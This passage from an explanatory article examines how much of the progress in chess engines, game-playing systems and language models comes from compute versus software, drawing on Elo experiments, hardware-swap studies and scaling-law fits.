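| 1,000-fold | 726 | 65 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 10,000-fold | 968 | 263 to 1 | 0.996 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, but it raises the odds by more than the previous increase did. If compute grows exponentially over time, so do the odds. The expected score hardly improves after the second tenfold increase. The claim about the shape of the relationship is true for Elo but false for odds and expected score.

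*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines systems that learn single-player tasks by trial and reward. The rewards did not track learning smoothly, so the researchers simulated two-player contests between the trained systems and calculated Elo scores from the results. They fitted a log-linear law instead of the usual power law because Elo is already logarithmic.

It is reasonable to prefer Elo for chess because a given gap in rating means the same odds at every level of play, and the measure does not depend on the choice of one opponent. Elo also has no built-in maximum, although the game may impose one. Neumann and Gros trained versions of AlphaZero on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, and found that ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, then levelled off as the programs approached perfect play. Chess programs may be far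 from that point, but the linear part of the trend does not show where levelling off would begin.

Other fields involve similar choices. Cutting temperature forecast error by a third of a degree is an 8% reduction when the error is 4°F and a 17% reduction when it is 2°F. Equal reductions in degrees therefore become larger in percentage terms as the error shrinks, and they cannot continue after it reaches zero.

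*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a more recent paper that Thompson co-authored, is mainly about the choice of measure. In it, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the leader's effective compute grows faster. They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers eventually disappears. On a measure without a limit, the gap can persist or grow.

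The chess line illustrates this. Suppose the leader's compute grows tenfold every five years and the other developer's every ten. The leader is 484 Elo points ahead after 20 years and 968 ahead after 40. But their expected scores against the fixed opponent in the table are 0.996 and 0.94 after 20 years, and both are above 0.99 after 40. Fogelson and colleagues argue that analysts should choose the measure that reflects what people value in a given field. They also treat performance in games as a power law in strength and cite the historical chess and Go data.

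In 2022, Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to the Elo rating itself rather than to strength. R² is higher for the log-linear form in chess (0.88 against 0.80) and for the power law in Go (0.63 against 0.49), but the values are not directly comparable. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 800 to 1,600 counts as much as the step from 1,600 to 3,200, so errors among weak programs carry more weight.

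A better comparison puts both errors in rating points. In Manso's thesis, the typical error of the chess power law is 0.06 on the logarithmic scale, or about 15% of the rating. That is roughly 180 points at a rating of 1,200, as large as the log-linear error, and about 440 points at 3,000. The log-linear form therefore describes chess ratings more accurately over most of the range, which is a better reason to prefer it than the difference in R².

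The Go fits are less clear. The thesis gives an exponent of 0.03 and an R² of 0.77, both considerably different from the paper's figures. The constant in the thesis formula is about 32, so the predicted performances are in the tens, far too low for Elo ratings. They would make sense as ranks on Manso's numerical scale, where a 6-dan amateur is 36. If he did use ranks for that fit, the change of unit may explain much of the disagreement with the paper.

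### The authors' case for causation

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that causal language would normally be a problem with data of this kind without a natural experiment or some equivalent. To show that compute improves performance, they supplement their regressions with experiments by the people who run the systems. Before NOAA buys a computer, for example, it takes a forecast that would have to be ready within a day and lets the calculation run for longer. If the forecast improves, the result helps justify funding for a machine that can finish the longer calculation in time.

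Their second argument is based on what buyers were willing to pay, which economists call revealed preference. Owners spent millions of dollars on larger systems. If they had not believed that more compute improved results, they could have replaced old machines with newer ones at the same or lower cost. Their possible exception is chess, where the cost of the computers used has fallen since 1997, so programmers may have had less reason to check that additional compute was worth the money. That weakens the argument for the last two decades of the chess record, and chess is the field with the best-known fit.

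These arguments make it very likely that more compute improves weather forecasts, and in chess, deeper search is a clear mechanism by which compute helps. All four claims require something like this to be true, but none follows from it alone. The share claim is the easiest to test against the invented history. In that history, a buyer who used ten times the compute would gain 100 points and might sensibly pay for it, even though compute caused only 41% of past progress.

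An experiment that doubles a model's running time measures the gain at only one point on the curve. To test the shape claim, researchers would need to repeat it over several tenfold increases and see whether the gain stays constant. The evidence for the sufficiency claim also covers only a small increase. An unchanged program can benefit from twice the time, but, as Thompson told Zewe, much larger increases required redesigned algorithms.

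Spending decisions somewhat support the necessity claim, since NOAA would presumably have chosen a cheaper way to improve its forecasts if it had known of one. But buyers made those decisions while compute was getting cheaper every year. If prices stopped falling, buyers might spend some of the money on programmers instead, and we can't tell from past purchases how much progress that would bring.

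### Who gets the credit for an algorithm that needs compute?

Thompson and colleagues say that compute's contribution includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This accounting choice affects the share credited to compute at least as much as any statistical detail does. The next table gives invented ratings for a program with old or new software on old or new hardware.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
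|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| New software | 1,050 | 1,500 |

The total gain is 500 points. New hardware alone adds 100 points, new software alone adds 50, and the other 350 appear only when the two are combined. Under the study's definition, those 350 points count toward compute's contribution, which comes to 450 points, or 90% of the gain.

This is a reasonable answer to a practical question. If the hardware had never improved, the new software would have reached only 1,050, so 450 points would have been missing. The authors were concerned about the end of Moore's law, and for that purpose it would be misleading to count a method as an independent source of progress if it is nearly useless on a slow machine. Monte Carlo tree search in Go, which needs many sample games, may be such a method.

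The same argument works in reverse. Without the new software, the new hardware would have reached only 1,100, and 400 points would have been missing. On that basis, software accounts for 80% of the gain. The two shares add up to 170%, so neither is a share of progress in the ordinary sense. If the 350 points that required both are split equally, hardware gets 275 and software 225, but this split is a convention that does not follow from the ratings.

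*Causal attribution by the chain rule* discusses this problem across several disciplines. When two factors change together, algebra can always divide the result into parts without any causal assumption. To interpret those parts causally, the researcher must decide what to hold fixed in an imagined alternative. The statistician R. A. Fisher held the effects of genes constant and let their frequencies change, because he wanted to isolate the direct force of natural selection. Economists who study discrimination often use the same algebra but focus on the part Fisher set aside. Disagreements persist because people are asking different questions.

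For compute, the authors compare the actual world with one that has slower machines but the same algorithms. This probably overstates how much would be lost without faster machines. Programmers who expected to stay on the old hardware would have looked for methods that suited it, and might have done better than the 1,050 points in the table. Game results cannot show how much better, because that depends on what their research would have found.

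The MIT study's definition covers algorithms that need more compute, but its regression also covers every other improvement that arrived in step with compute. In the invented history, that includes the software improvements worth 20 points a year, which would have worked on any machine. Hippke's result with modern chess software on a 1994 computer suggests that real programs also gained a good deal from improvements of this kind. Separating the two kinds requires ratings for all four combinations in the table, but the historical record consists almost entirely of old programs on old machines and new programs on new ones.

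## Controlled experiments: swapping chess software and hardware

Old chess programs still run on modern computers, and a modern program given less time to think plays much as it would on an old computer. Experimenters can therefore test combinations of software and hardware that the historical record lacks. They can measure the effect of compute by changing only the hardware, and the effect of software by changing only the program. Most of these experiments vary the thinking time or the number of positions searched per move instead of the hardware itself, because halving the time has nearly the same effect as halving the machine's speed.

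### A modern program on 1990s hardware

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of one of the strongest classical chess programs. It played 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke converted each speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a general measure of processor speed, and looked up when computers that fast went on sale. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, close to the 70 MIPS of the 486-DX4, a desktop processor from 1994. IBM beat Kasparov in 1997 with a 30-node computer and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

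Computers can be fast enough for an achievement before anyone has the algorithms for it, which Hippke calls a "hardware overhang." He estimated the overhang in chess at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). MIPS are an imperfect guide to how fast a processor runs a chess program, so this time he used speeds that people had measured with Stockfish. It examined 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. On the new graph, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level with hardware from 1997, whereas the PC programs of the time reached it in about 2006, a gap of about ten years. He now read his older graph as showing a gap of about 15 years.

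The conversion into years is rough, and Hippke allows an error of "a factor of a few" for most dates. In his results, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2,850 with about 80,000 positions a move. The 1995 Pentium could examine that many in 13 seconds, so Kasparov's level may have been within reach before 1997 in a slow tournament game. The factor of 100 to 1,000 looks too large for a gap of ten years. Interpolating between the two Pentiums gives about 28,000 positions a second for a PC of 1997. The Athlon processor that one rating list used in 2007 could examine 777,000, only about 28 times as many.

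### What a halving of compute costs

The 2021 experiment started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3,302 on the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL), which corresponds to 17.5 million positions a move. Hippke matched the program against a copy with half the time, then matched that copy against another with half its time, and continued for 12 halvings. He also plotted the results of a similar 2013 experiment with the program Houdini 3.

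| Positions per move before halving | Elo points lost, Stockfish 8 | Elo points lost, Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 14 | – |
| 8.7 million | 20 | – |
| 4.4 million | 28 | 79 |
| 2.2 million | 35 | 93 |
| 1.1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 546,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 273,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 137,000 | 175 | 156 |
| 68,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 34,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 17,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 8,500 | 335 | 280 |
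| 4,300 | – | 303 |

(Houdini's position counts were about 6% lower than those in the first column.)

Dividing the points lost by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which compute fell makes these losses comparable with the MIT average of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute. Stockfish 8 lost 97 points in total over the top four halvings. Four halvings are a factor of 16, and log10(16) is 1.204, so the rate is 97 / 1.204, or about 81 points per tenfold change. Over all 12 halvings, a factor of 4,096, it lost 1,399 points, which gives about 387. The bottom four alone give about 747. The rate varies too much for a single figure to describe even this one program, and the MIT average falls within its range.

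Houdini 3 also gained less from each doubling as its compute grew, but the decline was much smoother. Its rating fell by 421 points over the first four halvings from its highest compute level, a rate of 350 per tenfold change, while Stockfish 8 lost only 238 over almost the same range. Hippke suggested that one reason for the differences between ranges is that programmers tune for a few million positions a move or more, because they test most changes in very short games and enter their programs in tournaments with longer ones. He thought nobody tuned for much smaller numbers.

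The low rates at the top of the Stockfish column are uncertain. Hippke played only 100 games in the first match, which gives a standard error of roughly 15 to 35 points, depending on the number of draws, so the 14-point result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of 40 points or more. The Stockfish project's wiki page *Useful data* reports a larger effect. Developers gave one copy of the program eight times as much time as another, and it finished 218 points ahead over 1,000 games. If the program examined about a million positions a second, as the page assumes elsewhere, this test covered about the same range as the top three rows of the table, which add up to only 62 points.

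The openings may explain part of this difference. The project started its games from a set of prepared openings, while Hippke used none, and two strong copies of a program tend to draw when they always begin from the normal starting position. The project's data confirm that returns diminish, since an eightfold increase in time added 218 points in the longer games but about 390 in games one-sixth as long.

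Programmers had seen diminishing returns long before Stockfish. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Belle chess machine, had copies of it play each other at different search depths. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, but that a later experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which later built Deep Blue, instead projected a rating of 3,400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two projections.

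These experiments count against the claim that, for any single program, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of Elo, since equal gains took ever larger multiples of compute. Yet the historical line for chess is nearly straight. The most natural explanation is that as programs began to gain less from extra compute, programmers kept replacing them with ones that could make better use of faster machines.

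### Better programs or programs for bigger computers?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how much of the improvement in chess software was general and how much was only adaptation to faster hardware. He thought the distinction would help forecast what companies could achieve without more hardware if they one day put far more research effort into AI software, because only the general improvements are evidence of that.

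Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the old program gets more compute until it catches up. If the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware's compute in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute in the second, software has improved by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. The difference between those factors reflects software's adaptation to faster hardware. He added that the factor at the old level would understate what programmers could do, because few people still write software for slow machines.

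His design also limited the new program to the old machine's memory. It excluded libraries of openings, tables of solved endgames and learned rules if producing them had taken more compute than the old program's developers could have obtained. Otherwise the experiment would count earlier computation as human ingenuity. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean and convincing version of the experiment.

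### Old programs with more compute

Hippke attempted the missing half of the design in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He wanted to use the 1997 version of Fritz, but it could not communicate with modern testing software, so he chose Rebel 6, one of the leading programs of the 1990s. On a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium was 1,129 Elo points weaker than Stockfish 13 on a modern computer. Under the Elo formula, a program that much weaker should still draw about three games in a thousand. A match where one side scores nothing sets only a lower limit on the gap, so this experiment could not divide the progress between hardware and software.

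Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, which is about eight years newer. In those years the best processor for under $1,000 went from 10 million positions a second to 78 million, about an eightfold increase. Eight times the compute added 189 points to Stockfish 3, but it needed 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13. This factor of 32 is the *compute-equivalent gain* of the newer software, meaning how much compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one.

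The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided the hardware gain of 189 points by each gap and concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of progress and algorithms the rest. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they include only the software gain. The total progress from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 machine to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 machine also includes the hardware gain. If the gains simply add, hardware supplied 189 of 568 points (33%) using the CCRL gap, or 189 of 820 (23%) using the team's. Measured in doublings of compute instead of Elo, hardware provided three and software the equivalent of five, so hardware's share is three-eighths. All three estimates come from games of 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give similar results.

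The difference between 379 and 631 illustrates a general problem with self-play. The CCRL rates programs using games against many different opponents, while the Stockfish team tests new versions against old ones, which inflates the differences in rating. Hippke's table of halvings also comes from self-play, so its losses may be too large. In that case, a slowed-down Stockfish 8 is stronger than the table indicates, and his estimate of the overhang is too low.

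Christiano eventually got a comparison with Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion. He chose Stockfish 8 as the opponent because later versions contain neural networks, which take a great deal of compute to train. Summarising Hippke's results, he wrote that modern algorithms would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less spending on compute, and that modern hardware would have reduced the cost by far more than 1,000 times. Hardware progress therefore mattered much more than software progress at that level of play. He judged the reverse to be true at the level of 2015, because no practical amount of compute would have let the old algorithms keep up.

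That second result is evidence against the sufficiency claim in chess. Regan reports another case, a 2014 contest in which a current program running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times faster, so ten years of software progress were worth more than a factor of 50 in hardware speed. At the 1995 level, by contrast, the roughly two decades between Fritz and Stockfish 8 were worth a factor of only about 50. The two comparisons used different programs, but the pattern is what one would expect if newer software gets much of its advantage from having more compute.

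One reply to the Fritz results proposed a deliberately crude formula for the pattern, ignoring all constants:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + time.

If compute grows exponentially, so that log(compute) = t, then Elo = log(t) + t, and its rate of growth is 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes more before t = 1 and less afterwards, even though compute keeps growing exponentially. The formula is only a guess at the shape of the curves, but it explains how people who look at different decades can disagree about whether hardware or software matters more.

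### Estimates from rating lists

Before these experiments, researchers had to rely on published ratings. Katja Grace reviewed them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) and found that chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She called the estimates of hardware's contribution very noisy but consistent with about half of the improvement.

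The noise is easy to see in the rating list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has kept since the 1980s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that the association plays programs against each other on standard hardware, but that the standard changes. In 2008 the association doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of processor cores and moved to 64-bit software. The average program gained 120 points. At about the same time, the leading program, Rybka, got a major new version, which also jumped ahead on lists that had not changed their hardware. A graph of the best SSDF ratings therefore shows the hardware and software gains as a single jump.

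Grace tried to break down the 120 points using CCRL results for Rybka. Each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, and the move to 64 bits added about 30. That left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling of processor speed, although players on computer-chess forums usually put it at 60. In the MIT data, compute doubled about every 26 months. Hardware would therefore have added about 28 of Grace's 50 points a year (55%) if each doubling was worth 60 points, or 14 (28%) if it was worth 30.

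Grace also had direct evidence that software had improved. On equal hardware, a later version of Rybka was more than 200 Elo points stronger than the best version of 2006. She therefore doubted an older analysis by David Levy and Monty Newborn, who attributed each 200-point gain by the best programs between 1978 and 1989 to one extra level of search, made possible by faster hardware. Their analysis would mean that software made almost no progress in those 11 years.

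### Stockfish since 2020

In August 2020 Stockfish gained an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) for judging positions. Until then it had used rules that programmers wrote by hand. Neural networks usually take much longer to calculate than such rules, but a chess move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so NNUE recalculates only the part of its first layer that those pieces affect. When the developers turned this shortcut off in a later version, the program examined 46% fewer positions a second and lost about 68 points, according to *Useful data*.

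The first NNUE version, Stockfish 12, examined only about half as many positions a second as it would have with the old evaluation rules, but it played much better. In the project's tournament of nine versions, with games of about five seconds a side, it was between 174 and 217 points stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. The previous release had gained only about 30 points.

Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten rules entirely in 2024. The table below lists recent gains in the project's own tests, which run both versions on the same hardware. The last three columns give the change in rating on a separate list, the Computer Chess Index (2026), at three game lengths.

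| Release | Gain in the project's tests | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 over 15 | up to 50 | 54 | 2 | 22 |
| Stockfish 17 over 16 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Stockfish 18 over 17 | up to 46 | 31 | 10 | 27 |
| Stockfish 19 over 18 | up to 44 | – | – | – |

The project's figures for the first three rows add up to as much as 142 points, but the Index shows gains of only 92, 22 and 66. Self-play probably accounts for part of the difference, and the choice of openings may too. Either way, software has continued to improve on fixed hardware through the most recent release in 2026.

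These gains also required compute, however. Stockfish 18's developers could train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a program that uses a much larger neural network. For Stockfish 19, the number rose to hundreds of billions. Two versions may use the same hardware during a game even though one needed far more computation beforehand. An experiment that equalises only the playing hardware counts the result of that computation as better software.

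### The split depends on the order

*Useful data* also contains a rare set of results from which we can calculate ratings for all four combinations of old and new software with less and more compute. The project matched Stockfish 17, from 2024, against Stockfish 14, from 2021. Each side had either 10 or 60 seconds for the game, plus a small increment per move, so the longer games stand in for a machine six times as fast. With ordinary three-move openings, the results give the following ratings, with Stockfish 14 in short games set to zero.

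| | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 0 | 113 |
| Stockfish 17 | 108 | 185 |

If a user of Stockfish 14 installs Stockfish 17 and then buys the faster machine, the new software adds 108 of the 185 points (58%) and the hardware adds the other 77. If the user buys the machine first, the hardware adds 113 points and the software only 72 (39%). Whichever upgrade comes first accounts for most of the gain, even though the starting point, the end point and the games are the same.

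In this case the gains overlap, because a program that already plays very well has fewer games left to win. But the overlap depends on how the gains are measured. When the project used openings that give one side an advantage, which lead to fewer draws, the software gain was 165 points in short games and 164 in long ones, so the order hardly mattered.

The result is different again when measured by compute-equivalent gain. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in short games, and the project estimated that it would need 16 times as much in long ones. The 16 is an extrapolation, because the project tested long games only up to eight times as much time, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead at that point. On this measure the new software is a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning its value grows with the amount of compute. This partly answers Christiano's question.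 Over three years Stockfish improved a good deal even in short games, and it improved more where it had more compute.

As compute increases, the gain from the same software progress shrinks when measured in Elo from ordinary openings, stays constant in Elo from unbalanced openings, and grows in equivalent time. Anyone who gives a single percentage for the share of chess progress due to compute therefore has to specify the measure, the period, and the order in which software and hardware are swapped.

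### Memory, stored knowledge and draws

Hippke's experiments reduced speed but kept memory constant, although computers of the 1990s had much less of it. Chess programs use memory mainly for a hash table, which stores results for positions they have already examined so they don't have to search them again. In the Stockfish project's tests, cutting this table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games, and cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered the rating by 95 points in four-minute games. Such losses would change Hippke's dates, but they are small compared with the 1,399 points that Stockfish 8 lost in his results.

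Memory may be a more serious obstacle for neural networks. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal said that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 computer had. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, which reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached that level with half the compute. He noted that older machines might be unable to run Leela's larger networks. So some of the software progress since 2020 would probably have helped little on 1990s hardware.

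Stored knowledge makes less difference. Tables of solved endgames with up to six pieces added about 16 points to Stockfish 8's rating and only about 3 to Stockfish 15's. Hippke estimated that the largest tables, which cover seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 points, and thought opening libraries had little influence.

Draws are a bigger problem for measuring the strongest programs. Stockfish and other leading programs now draw nearly all their games against each other in longer matches on powerful hardware when they start from balanced openings. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, a lead of only 60 Elo points, but the lead would be about 390 points if the draws were left out. Stockfish's developers therefore use unbalanced openings to reveal differences in strength, but the size of the gap then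 depends on the openings they choose.

Regan outlines an argument that draws may limit Elo ratings. Suppose a strong program could draw some fraction d of its games against any opponent, however good. The opponent's expected score could never exceed 1 − d/2. With d = 0.5 that is 0.75, so no opponent could earn a rating more than about 190 points above the program's from their games. If d were 0.1, the limit would be about 510 points. Nobody knows the true value of d, but flattening at the top of a compute curve may partly reflect programs approaching perfect play rather than the usefulness of extra calculation.

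### How far chess resembles other problems

Several readers of Christiano's proposal doubted that chess could teach us much about AI in general. One argued that people choose chess for its long history and consistent measurements, which favors a problem with slow, steady progress. Chess programs improved for decades through many small tricks and more compute. In other areas, a single paper might reduce the required compute by 20 orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all the progress came from hardware. The reader saw no reason to expect future AI to fall near chess in that range.

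Christiano answered that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs of that size on problems people already cared about. He described machine learning, too, as "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and thought it better to collect evidence from several fields than to dismiss each as unrepresentative. Grace's review did this for areas including Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulations. It found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would put hardware's share between one half and two thirds. She warned that people tend to publicise problems on which algorithms have done especially well, which would make the estimated software share too high.

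A reader who knew Go programs raised another objection. KataGo, a Go program with a trained neural network, holds a strong amateur rank (5-dan) on an online server while using a single processor core and hardly any search. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters. Measured by the compute used in play, this is an enormous software gain. The reader attributed it mainly to hardware, because the search methods were old and only newer machines had made it practical to train such networks. Christiano replied that improvements to neural networks might still follow patterns similar to those in other software. But a swap experiment on KataGo would also have to vary training compute, which neither positions per second nor thinking time measures.

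## Scaling experiments: what more compute buys a learning system

A learning system such as KataGo can gain strength from training compute as well as inference compute. Board games are useful for studying both because researchers can train many copies of one system with different amounts of compute and have them play each other.

### AlphaZero: fewer positions, more calculation

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learns a game from only its rules. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results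 of the games. This stores what the searches computed in the network, which then guides the next round of searches.

In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. A program that examines 1/875 as many positions should be about 710 points weaker, according to the MIT study's trend line for chess.

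The count of positions leaves out AlphaZero's training, which took most of its compute. AlphaZero played its training games against itself on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, and DeepMind used 64 newer ones to adjust the network. Training for chess took nine hours, so the games alone used 45,000 chip-hours. In the match, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs with a minute per move, which comes to about four chip-hours for a 60-move game. If the chips were comparable, the training games took as much compute as more than 11,000 match games.

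Stockfish's developers objected that the fixed time per move and the small hash table had handicapped their program. DeepMind played a second match of 1,000 games under conditions closer to a normal tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero still had four TPUs that Stockfish could not use. The matches therefore show that a program can win while searching far fewer positions, but not that it can win with less compute.

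### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021) studied the two budgets separately with Hex, a game that needs much less compute. Two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The board can be any size, so small boards provide easier versions of the same problem. Jones trained AlphaZero-style players with different amounts of compute and found that Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 500 points per tenfold increase. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that this slope was the same across board sizes. Larger boards needed more compute to reach the same level of play, but by a predictable amount, so Jones could use experiments on small boards to forecast results on larger ones.

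Jones also found that a system trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how often the system will play. If training uses T units of compute and all the games the system will ever play use I units, ten times as much training changes the total from T + I to 10T + I/15. The new total is lower only if I is more than about 9.6 times T.

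Suppose that, for a given strength at Hex, every tenfold increase in training compute (T) cuts the compute needed in use (I) by a factor of 15. Then I is proportional to T^(−1.18), because log10(15) is about 1.18. The total, T + I, is lowest when I = T/1.18, or about 85% of T, so a developer would use the least compute by dividing it almost equally between training and use.

### Chess without search

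Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went further and removed almost all search from play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained Transformers to predict the evaluations. During a game, a trained network rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating.

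The largest network, with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish because it sometimes failed to finish off a won game. When its five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

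Search still made a large difference in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between programs. Leela Chess Zero's evaluation network was rated 2,418 without search and 2,858 with 400 search simulations per move. The corresponding ratings for AlphaZero were 1,992 and 2,470. The new network reached 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data reached 2,711.

Larger networks played better. The smallest of the three main networks had 9 million parameters and a rating of 2,025, and the largest was 30 times the size and rated 274 points higher. All three learned from the same data, so training compute grew roughly in proportion to size, and each tenfold increase in compute added about 185 points. The last doubling in size added 40 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether an even larger network would match Stockfish or whether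 that would take a different design. They also found that networks with 7 million or more parameters began to memorise their examples when trained on only 10,000 games, but not when trained on a larger dataset.

The network needs little search during a game because Stockfish did the searching beforehand. Method still matters without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's newer Transformers, which are adapted to chess, play better than theirs at a similar size and with fewer operations. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of these, BT4, also reaches grandmaster level without search, although the paper's own test against a person was only a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2,100.

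### The scaling law for language models

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3, and 13.5% gives a loss of 2. Researchers average the loss over text that the model has not seen and find that it depends on training compute, C, roughly as

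loss = E + a × C^(−k).

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent k determines how fast it falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experiments can produce different exponents.

The compute needed to halve the reducible loss depends heavily on k. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and found k = 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, which cuts it by about 19%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times the compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found k = 0.154, using different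 data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. With their exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left, k = 0.093 | Reducible loss left, k = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 81% | 70% |
| 100-fold | 65% | 49% |
| 1,000-fold | 53% | 35% |
| 10,000-fold | 42% | 24% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 28% | 12% |

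Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so the claim that steady progress takes exponentially growing compute is true if progress is measured in percentage cuts. The claim is too optimistic for equal absolute cuts, because each one requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. With k = 0.093, lowering the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 3 times the compute, from 0.5 to 0.4 takes 11 times, and from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 1,700 times.

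### What later work corrected

The best-known early version of the law comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in each of three factors, parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

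Their exponent for compute was 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Much of the difference from 0.093 comes from the formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no irreducible part, although they expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. For a curve with an irreducible part, the exponent that a pure power law would show at any point is

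apparent exponent = k × reducible loss / total loss.

If half the loss is reducible, a fit that leaves out the irreducible part gives an exponent of 0.047 when k is actually 0.093. This probably explains why *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, found values of about 0.05 in nearly all studies that used such fits.

A second correction, more important in practice, concerned how to divide extra compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the difference to three choices in the 2020 study. It used small models, left the parameters that represent individual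 tokens out of its count of model size, and began training with a warm-up of fixed length.

Hoffmann and colleagues described loss in terms of the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

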